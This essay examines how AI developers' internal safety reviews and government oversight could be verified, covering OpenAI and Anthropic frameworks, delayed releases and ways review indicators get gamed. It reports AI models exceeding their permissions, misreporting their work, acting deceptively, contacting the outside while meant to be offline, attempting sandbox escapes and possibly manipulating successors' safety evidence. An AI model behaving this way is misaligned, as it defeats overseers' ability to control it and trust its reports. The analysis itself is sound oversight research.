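The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, centers on a Risk Report that covers all of the company's released models and some internal ones. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group that appoints a majority of the directors, oversee the executives.

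| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Staff, in one report on capabilities and another on safeguards | In-house experts, who draft the Risk Report |
| Reviews it | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company | Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders |
| Decides | OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the group's recommendation | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy |
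| Oversees | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Trust, which learn of the decision after approval |
| Publishes | Findings with each frontier release | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a much more capable model |

Anthropic's board and Trust must also approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The executives' staff write the report, so they have some control over how much it depends on that argument.

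OpenAI has been changing its arrangements since July, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it announced a rewrite of the framework. It also dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear whether the group sees every one.

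The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was broadly similar. It allowed the general release of a model that had reached a dangerous capability level only after a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### Where dissent would leave a trace

If OpenAI's leadership went ahead with a release against the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, the disagreement would show up as a rejected recommendation. In its announcement of the 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier release, but this doesn't commit it to publishing advice that the leadership overruled.

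Anthropic sends the internal criticism with the Risk Report to its executives, then to the board and the Trust, but doesn't commit to publishing it. The authors can also use it to improve the report, so an objection that succeeds may not appear in the public version, just as the surveillance court's questions didn't appear in the old yearly counts. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and could notice if a serious objection went unanswered. Before July, all staff with regular clearance received it. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly summary of those reports.

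Outside reviewers are the most likely source of public dissent. Anthropic asks them to list the claims they disagree with and restricts what they publish only to protect confidential information. This can produce objections such as METR's criticism of the argument about automated research. But outside review is compulsory only if the Trust requests it, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The timing also weakens outside review, because Anthropic sends reviewers the report after the executives have approved it and within a week of giving it to the board. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Their objections can still affect the next decision, and Anthropic hopes eventually to complete outside review before the board finishes its own.

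Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, want developers to set up independent bodies that publish reasoned decisions, some of them binding. They praise Anthropic's Trust as innovative but point out that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override it. Both authors sit on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, so they are recommending something like their own institution. According to the board, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of its more than 300 recommendations "either whole or in part". Like the surveillance court's modification rate, this figure weights trivial and important changes equally.

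### The delays of August and September

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios later suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking risks.

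By August 18, OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. A review held only for appearances would be unlikely to lead to that much overhead, although the figure comes from OpenAI.

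OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first model the company had planned to release at the Critical level for hacking, and that OpenAI would therefore limit the release, which the surveillance court's statisticians would count as a modification.

Anthropic, meanwhile, insisted that its safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, which gave them reasons to appear responsible and to keep releasing products. Their different decisions don't show which company reviewed its models more carefully, because their models and safeguards also differed.

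A second pause followed an incident on September 20, in which an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline during training found a way to contact a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The interval between alert and stop is useful evidence about an approval process because it shows how quickly a warning takes effect.

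### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. This was a different model from the one in the September 20 incident. OpenAI had meant to put Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, to handle long tasks with little human help.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking back and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behavior than its predecessor did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users what work it had done. The model had improved at persisting when a task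 became difficult. This improvement and the unauthorized actions may stem from the same change, because a model that has learned to persist may also persist when it should stop and ask.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, between 17 and 47 days after the planned October launch. It also went into its September 29 developer conference without the new model. The revenue it lost isn't public, and the wider training pause would have disrupted its plans in those weeks anyway. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had only recently resumed training, after cutting its models off from the internet.

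Refusing to approve a model's release can set a developer back less than it seems to, because the developer can train the model further and release the result under the next version number. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from GPT-6.1 this way, OpenAI lost some weeks and paid for extra training, but most of its investment in the model wasn't wasted.

### Would an outsider recognize a manufactured refusal?

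Nobody has documented a case of an AI developer staging a refusal to release a model, and OpenAI's refusal in September was probably genuine. A developer loses little by rejecting a decoy it never wanted to release, but OpenAI had intended this model for its main products. The explanation was also embarrassing, because the company admitted that its newest model was more deceptive than the one already on sale.

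Still, outsiders have some reason to doubt that OpenAI really wanted to release the model. In both Mint's and Rai's accounts, the October plan comes from the same newspaper report as the refusal. A launch date OpenAI had announced beforehand would be better evidence. The refusal was also good publicity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had joined calls for slower development that same month, and the company was facing questions about several security incidents.

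A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI might have held the model back for purely commercial reasons. The refusal would then be sincere, but weaker evidence that a safety review can stop a model customers would have liked.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it published the result of a test built after the Hugging Face break-in. The test measures how often a model goes beyond its authorized target when facing a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 0% for the new model, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. Jain gave no such figure for GPT-6.1 in the remarks that Mint and Rai relay. If OpenAI published results for GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 on this test, outsiders could see whether the refused model was worse than the one before it and whether the next had improved.

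They would also want to know who chose the test. Mint reports that in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was *more* likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack a software supplier without authorization. The two tests measure different things, so both results can be right, but a developer that chooses its own test can choose the one that makes its model look better.

Jain also did not say who stopped the model. The Safety Advisory Group may have advised against release, the executives may have overruled advice to go ahead, or the product team may have withdrawn the model before anyone had to refuse it. Outsiders would draw a different conclusion about whether the approval process works in each case. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the group's dated recommendation, even months later.

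### Anthropic's pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. That commitment would have made some refusals much easier to interpret, but Anthropic dropped it in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24.

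Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has that lead. It also promises to delay if necessary to match its competitors when all of them have strong safeguards. According to its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

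Critics object that Anthropic's employees had presented the policy as an explicit commitment and encouraged people to hold the company to it. Anthropic withdrew the commitment before having to keep it, so nobody will find out whether the company would have kept it.

Under Anthropic's old policy, an outsider could at least ask whether a model had reached the next level without adequate safeguards and, if so, whether the company had paused. Now Anthropic can usually go ahead without breaking a promise. A pause would be voluntary, so it would be harder to tell a sincere one from one made for appearances.

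But the old promise was vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached the next level, and finding that it had could be very expensive. On February 10, two weeks before the change, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. Reviewers in that position have a motive to find that a model hasn't reached the threshold. Anthropic's assessments may become more candid now that they are less likely to force a halt, but that benefit is speculative, and outsiders have certainly lost a promise they could check.

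OpenAI had loosened its rules the year before. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it wouldn't release any model with more than a "medium" risk, and that its revised framework let it release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so it wouldn't necessarily have ruled out GPT-6 Astra. Still, comparisons of a developer's refusals across several years should account for changes in the standard its reviewers applied.

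### What governments ask for as proof

In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (*Trust but Verify*, 2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify what they claim. They note that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits, and a California bill, AB 1405, concerns a public registry of AI auditors.

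The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to develop a framework under which companies give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. On September 29, leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that provides for outside assessment and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. Vellante (2026), in *The AI control gap*, calls these commitments a good start but notes that the accord creates neither penalties nor a public authority with guaranteed access.

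| Demand | Evidence | Could a developer satisfy it on paper? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An outside assessment and an independent board committee | Largely, if it can choose a friendly assessor or a narrow question |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, a report with each new model, incident reports | Partly. A vague framework is easy to follow, but an incident often has witnesses outside the company |
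| Illinois's SB 315 | An audit | That depends on whether the auditors read documents or repeat some of the tests |
| California's AB 1405 | An auditor's entry in a registry | Yes. The entry identifies the auditor but doesn't show that the work was good |
| Federal review before release | Access to the model itself | Hardly, because officials can test the model, but the public may never see the result |

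The federal review requests the best evidence but publishes the least of it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the White House planned to keep the framework secret and had reportedly told the federal center that tests AI models to stop publishing its assessments. A company could then advertise that a model had completed the 30-day review without customers knowing what the review involved. The same summer, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a restricted rollout for two weeks. The developers are very unlikely to have staged these delays, which came from outside the companies, but without published criteria nobody can tell whether the delays reflected careful testing or politics.

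De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, with written reasons. De Mooy also proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. The written reasons would probably be more useful than the figures. A yearly count of refusals would have the same problems as the surveillance court's count and would cover far fewer cases.

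An audit can also check the wrong thing. Anthropic already commissions a review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, but under its policy this review won't cover "substantive outcomes". In 2024, in an earlier review of its own compliance described in its log of changes, the company found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. It also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The missing techniques matter far more than the delay, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. An auditor could find the delay by checking dates, but would have to understand the tests to notice the missing techniques. Anthropic judged the risk from both lapses to be very low, and it deserves some credit for disclosing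 them.

If a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company also has a reason to promise less in it. OpenAI and Anthropic now separate what the law requires from what they say they do beyond it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, includes a section on who is responsible for managing risk. According to OpenAI's announcement, the document explains how the company's practices fit California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, while the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in a separate document. This separation can be a sensible way to keep ambitious goals that a company might miss, but regulators may be unable to enforce the strongest promises.

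OpenAI has since suggested rules that would also bind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at a series of capability thresholds before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI says its own pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its pledge. A shared rule could reduce that disadvantage, but the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or what would count as passing, so companies could comply on paper if they wrote an easy test.

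### When an earlier model helps prepare the evidence

Auditors and board members need to know where the evidence came from, and at Anthropic some of it is likely to come from Claude. By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, by the company's own measure. If the file for a new model contained ten analyses, each with an independent 26% chance of having been led by Claude, the chance that Claude led at least one would be about 95%. The share for safety analyses could be higher or lower, since the 26% covers all kinds of research and development.

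Anthropic warns in its policy that models in heavy use inside AI companies could manipulate both the training of their successors and the safety evidence. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, the whole industry adopt "very high evidentiary standards" and carefully analyze whether the evidence itself is suspect. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow such recommendations unilaterally, but it does plan to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI analyze them for problems. A reviewer could use the logs to see how an earlier model produced a result, though a closely related model reading them may share the earlier model's blind spots.

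GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated High for the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems where it trains new ones. These attempts are better evidence than a written assurance because a successful escape is hard to dispute. A failed attempt is less informative, since the models may lack the skill or, in the worst case, may not be trying.

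The faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release would be especially damaging here. If a team runs safety tests with a model that misreports its own work, the file for the next model may describe tests that nobody ran. A model that is refused release may still be used internally, and Jain described OpenAI's bar as particularly high for models that go to users. However, OpenAI has introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees use it, which the company's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra calls "blocking".

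The public may also learn about an internal model late. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and it could use the model to help develop a successor during that time.

### Four hypothetical ways to manufacture dissent

If a regulator or a board committee judged developers by how often their reviewers refused, objected or imposed conditions, developers could game that measure in the four ways below. These methods are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that a developer uses any of them. Each also has an innocent version that would look similar in the review records.

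Developers save many versions of a model during training and release few of them. A team could submit a decoy, a version it had already decided not to release, and let the board reject it. The record would show a refusal for good technical reasons, all of them true. Someone checking later could ask whether the team had prepared for a launch before the decision by reserving computing capacity, briefing customers or writing documentation. A team might also submit an early model innocently, because it wants the board's opinion.

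A review board could approve a model on condition that the team monitor it for misuse, even though engineers had turned the monitoring on a week earlier. The file would record a conditional approval, but the review would have added no safeguard. System logs could reveal this by showing that the monitoring began before the board set the condition. Such a condition can still be useful if it stops the team from removing the monitoring later to save money.

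Company boards could already script their challenges, and with language models the writing takes almost no effort. A team preparing a release also knows which tests it has run, so it can suggest objections that those tests answer and leave out the ones that would require two more weeks of testing. Quick answers alone don't show that an objection was scripted, because good preparation also produces them. But if the board raised twenty objections over a year and none led to a new test, a delay or a change to the model, the objections were probably either scripted or trivial.

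A team could divide a single release into five requests, covering the chat product, access for software developers, the coding tool, control of a user's computer, and unrestricted hacking ability. If nobody had planned to offer the last one, the board could refuse only that request and raise the refusal rate for the release from zero to 20%, while the company still sold exactly the product it had intended to sell. OpenAI also divided a release when it limited access to Astra's hacking abilities, but that restriction may have removed a real danger. A refusal changes what is released only if someone would otherwise have released the part that was held back.

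Splitting a submission can also make the decision worse, because the parts may pass separately when the whole would not. Suppose a board refuses anything with more than a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and a submission is split into five parts, each with an independent 2% chance. Every part is under the limit, but the chance that at least one causes serious harm is nearly 10%.

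## Which indicators survive being targeted

Splitting a release into five requests or refusing a decoy can raise a board's refusal rate without anyone examining the model more closely. A little algebra shows how easily a board can change that rate, and why a few other indicators are harder to change.

### What goes into a rejection rate

Suppose a share *p* of submissions is flawed. The board stops a share *h* of the flawed ones (its catch rate) and a share *f* of the sound ones (its false-alarm rate). Its rejection rate is

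$$r = ph + (1-p)f$$

Suppose 5% of the submissions to a careful board are flawed, and the board rejects 80% of the flawed ones and 1% of the sound ones. Its overall rejection rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 4.95%. A board that rejects 4.95% of its submissions at random has the same rate. Now suppose a regulator requires boards to reject at least 10%.

| Board | Flawed submissions stopped, of 50 | Sound submissions refused, of 950 | Rejection rate |
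|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 9.5 | 4.95% |
| Lottery | 2.5 on average | 47 on average | 4.95% |
| Careful, after meeting the quota | 40 | 60 | 10% |
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 5% |

A perfect board would miss the quota. The careful board can meet it by raising its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 6.3%, without catching any more flaws.

Those extra refusals cost something. Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI risk software, points out that people usually leave wrongful refusals out when they work out what a review is worth. In the notation above, the value of reviewing one submission is

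$$phL - (1-p)fK - c$$

where *L* is the loss from a flaw that gets through, *K* is the cost of refusing something sound, and *c* is the cost of the review, including the delay. The quota leaves the first term unchanged and makes the second more than six times as large.

A board can raise its refusal rate more easily with decoys, which are worthless proposals submitted to be refused. If the careful board's colleagues add 57 decoys to every thousand real proposals and the board refuses all 57, its refusal rate rises above 10% without it refusing any more sound work. A board that approved all six of its models last year would have needed only one decoy to report a refusal rate of 14%.

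Because false alarms can't be negative, the share of flawed submissions the board catches (*h*) can't exceed its refusal rate divided by the share of submissions that are flawed (*r*/*p*). If later audits find that 5% of submissions were flawed and the board refused 1%, it caught at most a fifth of the flaws. Once the refusal rate becomes a target, the board can refuse sound work or decoys to raise *r*, which raises this limit even if the board catches no more flaws.

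### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out a standard economic model of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. It opens with the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, both groups can be right about how teachers respond, and a fixed salary can still be the best contract.

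Applied to a review, the argument goes like this. A reviewer spends *x* hours reading evidence, which nobody can measure, and *y* hours writing objections, which anybody can count. She earns a bonus *a* for each hour's worth of objections, and her effort has a cost *C* that depends only on her total hours. She chooses *x* and *y* to maximize

$$ay - C(x+y)$$

If she moves an hour from reading to writing, she earns *a* more and works no harder. So any bonus above zero makes her stop reading altogether. With no bonus, she has no reason to prefer either task and can divide her time as the job requires. If objections are worthless without reading, the employer should pay nothing extra for them.

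Real reviewers aren't so extreme, since most have some pride in their work and some fear of approving a disaster. But the general result holds in less extreme cases too. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for every other task that competes with it for the same person's attention. The model also assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed salary. If a reviewer would otherwise do nothing, a fixed salary won't help.

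Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work. In their model, an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, and tie rewards strongly to results only for the first. A developer could have one person check the release file for gaps and judge that person by the number found. The people who decide whether the AI model is safe would have a fixed salary and no quota. Instead of rewarding the task it wants done, the employer can also remove competing work, such as by freeing board members from product deadlines in the week of a review.

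### When faking a signal costs more

A salary without bonuses removes one reason to fake a good record, but outsiders still want a way to recognize a careful reviewer. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied the same problem in hiring, where employers can't see how productive an applicant will be. He used "indices" for characteristics that applicants can't change, such as age, and "signals" for those they can, such as education. A signal distinguishes more productive applicants from less productive ones only if it is easier for the more productive ones to acquire.

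In his example, half the applicants might be worth 1 to an employer and half might be worth 2. Getting *y* units of education takes *y* in money and effort for the less productive applicants, and half as much for the more productive ones. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would gain 1 by qualifying, so she won't if *y\** is above 1. A more productive applicant needs only *y\**/2 in money and effort to qualify, so she will if *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though education teaches nobody anything in this example.

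An indicator has to be harder for careless reviewers to satisfy than for careful ones, and making it hard for both isn't enough. Requiring every review to take twenty minutes is no harder on a careless reviewer than on a careful one. Writing a detailed objection used to be harder for the careless reviewer, but a language model can now write one for her.

An informative signal can still be wasteful. If employers in the example ignored education, everyone would earn the average, 1.5. With the signal, the less productive earn 1 and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education, so both groups are worse off. An approval process should prefer indicators that reviewers can produce only by reviewing, so that the effort spent on the signal also goes into the review.

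### Four tests of an indicator

Two tests follow from Spence. The first is whether the indicator depends on facts the reviewer doesn't control. A board can choose how many models to refuse, but not whether someone else has put a false test score in the file. The second is whether faking the indicator takes more work than doing the review. If a reviewer can find a planted error only by reading the file, faking the review would save her no work.

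An indicator is also easier to game when people can predict what will be checked. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of a subject an examination would cover, so that they would have to learn all of it. Similarly, a reviewer who knows which files an auditor will open can prepare only those files.

The remaining test is whether somebody with no stake in the result does the measuring, and the best evidence for it comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits of their emissions, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that an audit often cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, so some auditors had presumably invented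 their numbers. The researchers sent independent technicians to measure the same pollutants at the same places and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just under the limit.

For two years, about half of the 473 plants, chosen at random, had to use an auditor whom the researchers also assigned at random. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee high enough to cover the measurements. Technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution.

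The researchers introduced all these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Assigning auditors at random may have done little without the repeat visits, or the reverse. Still, few studies of gaming measure a reform's effect on the outcome people care about, as this one did with air and water pollution. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that the state regulator then began changing its rules to make audits independent.

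### The indicators compared

The table below applies the four tests to indicators from all the cases. "Possible" means that a disinterested outsider could take the measurement, although the organization often does it itself.

| Indicator | Depends on facts the reviewer doesn't control? | Does faking cost more than reviewing? | Unpredictable? | Measured by someone with no stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
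| Rejection rate | No | No | No | Possible |
| Number of objections | No | No | No | Possible |
| Modification rate | No | No | No | Possible |
| Completed checklists | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Minuted dissent | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Planted tests | Yes | Yes, if they stay secret | If they stay secret | Possible |
| Changes traced to objections | Partly | Partly | No | Possible |
| Independent re-review | Yes | Usually | If someone draws the cases at random | If the organization can't choose the reviewer |
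| After-the-fact audit | Yes | Partly, since people can repair files | If nobody announces it | If the auditor is independent |
| Costly delay | Partly | If the planned launch was real | No | No |
| Later careers of dissenters | Partly | Probably | No | Possible |

These ratings are judgments, and any indicator would do worse if it were badly run. The easiest way to game an indicator varies a good deal from one to another.

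| Indicator | Easiest way to game it | Case that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Refuse something harmless, or a decoy | Permission prompts in Claude Code |
| Number of objections | Have a language model write them | Reviews at AI conferences |
| Modification rate | Ask for more than necessary, so that the reviewer can cut it | The US surveillance court |
| Completed checklists | Tick every box | Operating rooms in Copenhagen |
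| Minuted dissent | Agree the questions and answers beforehand | Company boards |
| Planted tests | Find out who the tester is | Airport screening |
| Changes traced to objections | Leave an obvious fault for reviewers to find | Validation of bank models |
| Independent re-review | Pick a friendly second reviewer, or show her the first verdict | Pollution audits in Gujarat |
| After-the-fact audit | Rebuild the file before the auditor arrives | The FBI's Woods Files |
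| Costly delay | Delay a launch that nobody had planned | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Later careers of dissenters | Promote one mild critic | None of the cases followed dissenters' careers |

The first five indicators all fail because the people being assessed produce what is counted. A change traced to an objection is a somewhat better indicator because it also leaves evidence outside the minutes, such as system logs. However, judging whether the change mattered takes much longer than counting.

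Costly delay has a weakness by Spence's condition. A month's delay costs careless and careful developers about the same revenue, so the cost alone doesn't separate them. Only the careful developer also cares about preventing the harm. Suppose a delay costs $100 million and earns $20 million worth of good publicity. A developer that doesn't care about safety won't choose it. But if governments start favoring developers that have delayed a model, and that favor is worth $500 million, every developer will choose a model to delay, whether or not it cares about safety.

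Organizations sometimes accept such setbacks without waiting for pressure. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how St George's, a London hospital trust, drew attention to its own bad results in heart and lung transplants in 2000. It suspended the program before the government withdrew its status as a transplant center. This is better evidence of sincerity than a delay that an organization publicizes as an achievement, though the trust may have expected to be found out.

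The careers of dissenters might show whether an organization values disagreement or only records it. Promoting a critic gives her real influence, which deters companies that only want to look tolerant. But a developer may have only two or three prominent dissenters in a decade, and some will leave for unrelated reasons. If outsiders scored companies on this, employees would also learn that dissent helps a career, and some would dissent for that reason.

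### Four catches out of four

Planted tests do well in the table, but a release board faces very few of them. Suppose an outside team hides one flaw in each of four submissions and the board finds all four. A board that catches a fraction *h* of flaws does this with probability *h*⁴, which is 5% when *h* is about 47%. At the 95% confidence level, a perfect score is therefore compatible with a board that misses more than half of all flaws.

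To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of flaws, a board would need to catch 29 in a row. At four tests a year, that takes more than seven years, by which time the members and the models will have changed. Even a good board will often miss a flaw in a given year. One that catches 80% of flaws has only a 41% chance of finding all four.

With four tests a year, much of the variation in a reviewer's results is luck, which is a reason not to attach much pay to them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker who dislikes risk needs extra pay of ½*ρa*²*σ*² to accept a bonus, where *ρ* measures her dislike of risk, *a* is the bonus per unit and *σ*² is the variance of the measurement. The organization would therefore be paying reviewers extra to put up with luck. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a gentler response to a missed planted error, such as giving the reviewer a break,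 a different task or more training. Reviewers then have less reason to look for ways around the tests.

### Flaws that nobody thought to plant

Planted flaws can only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of flaw that the people planting them can imagine. This limitation matters little at an airport, where attackers mostly carry known kinds of weapon, but it might matter a lot for a successor model that is better than its reviewers at some kinds of work.

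Suppose, for illustration, that a board catches 90% of flaws of familiar kinds and 10% of unfamiliar ones, and that its tests plant only familiar ones. If half the real flaws are unfamiliar, the board catches 50% overall but scores 90% on the tests. If four-fifths are unfamiliar, it catches 26% and still scores 90%. The gap could grow this way from one model to the next without any change in the test results.

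Ghanem's ratio for pairs of builder and checker can measure the gap. Here it is the reviewer's miss rate on the builder's own flaws divided by her miss rate on independently planted ones. In the example, the board misses 10% of planted flaws. When half the real flaws are unfamiliar, it misses 50% of the real ones, so the ratio is 5. Ghanem wants a separate ratio for each kind of flaw and a new measurement whenever a model changes, so a release board would have to start again with every release. The ratio can also include only real flaws that somebody eventually finds, through an audit or an incident.

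Software security provides some encouraging evidence. Ghanem describes a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems searched real open-source programs without human help. The systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, so their skill at finding planted flaws evidently carried over to some natural ones. But nobody knows how many natural flaws they missed. Software flaws are also unusually easy to prove, since a crash can confirm that one exists, whereas a reviewer who suspects that a model has a hidden aim may have no comparable proof.

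### Planting errors in the safety evidence

A developer could plant a flaw in the model itself. It might train a version to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, as researchers have done in experiments, and submit that version for approval. This would test the whole process, including the technical evaluations. But building such a model is expensive, and few people could do it without the release team finding out.

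Planting errors in the evidence takes much less effort. An outside tester could take the board's copy of the release file and swap two test scores, change the version of the model that a test used, or remove the page on which a test failed. The tester would give a sealed list of the changes to somebody outside the release team. After the board reached a provisional decision, that person would open the list, restore the true file and ask the board to confirm its decision. As with the permission prompts that Anthropic altered, reviewers would see something false but nothing dangerous would happen. None of the cases includes a test like this, so the argument for it rests on reasoning.

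Each file could hold ten errors instead of one, which would ease the shortage of tests. But thirty errors in three files provide less evidence than thirty independent tests, because the same people read all of a file, perhaps while tired. If they skip an appendix, they miss every error in it.

The errors planted to test a board should be ones that would change its decision, since finding misprints doesn't show that the board can catch serious problems. Some should be in the test logs and not in the summary. If an earlier AI model wrote the summary, an error in the logs would show whether anybody compares the two. That comparison may be the most valuable part of reviewing a successor model.

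A board might respond by running software that compares every number in the summary with the logs, which would let it score well without its members reading much. This form of gaming seems acceptable because the software would also find real discrepancies, but the score would then measure the software rather than the board's judgment. The tests can show whether anyone reads the file, which meeting minutes can't, but not whether the board would recognize a dangerous model from an honest file.

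Members may resent the tests, or waste an afternoon on a false score when they could have been examining a real one. The worst risk is that someone could forget to restore the file, so the doctored copy should never leave the board, and nobody should release a model based on the provisional decision.

### What a second review can add

Planted tests give a catch rate for invented flaws, and an independent second review can give a rough one for real flaws. Suppose one team finds 12 problems in a release file, a second team finds 10 without seeing the first team's list, and 6 problems appear on both lists. The first team caught 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests a catch rate of about 60% and a total of about 20 problems, including about four that neither team found. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a later catch.

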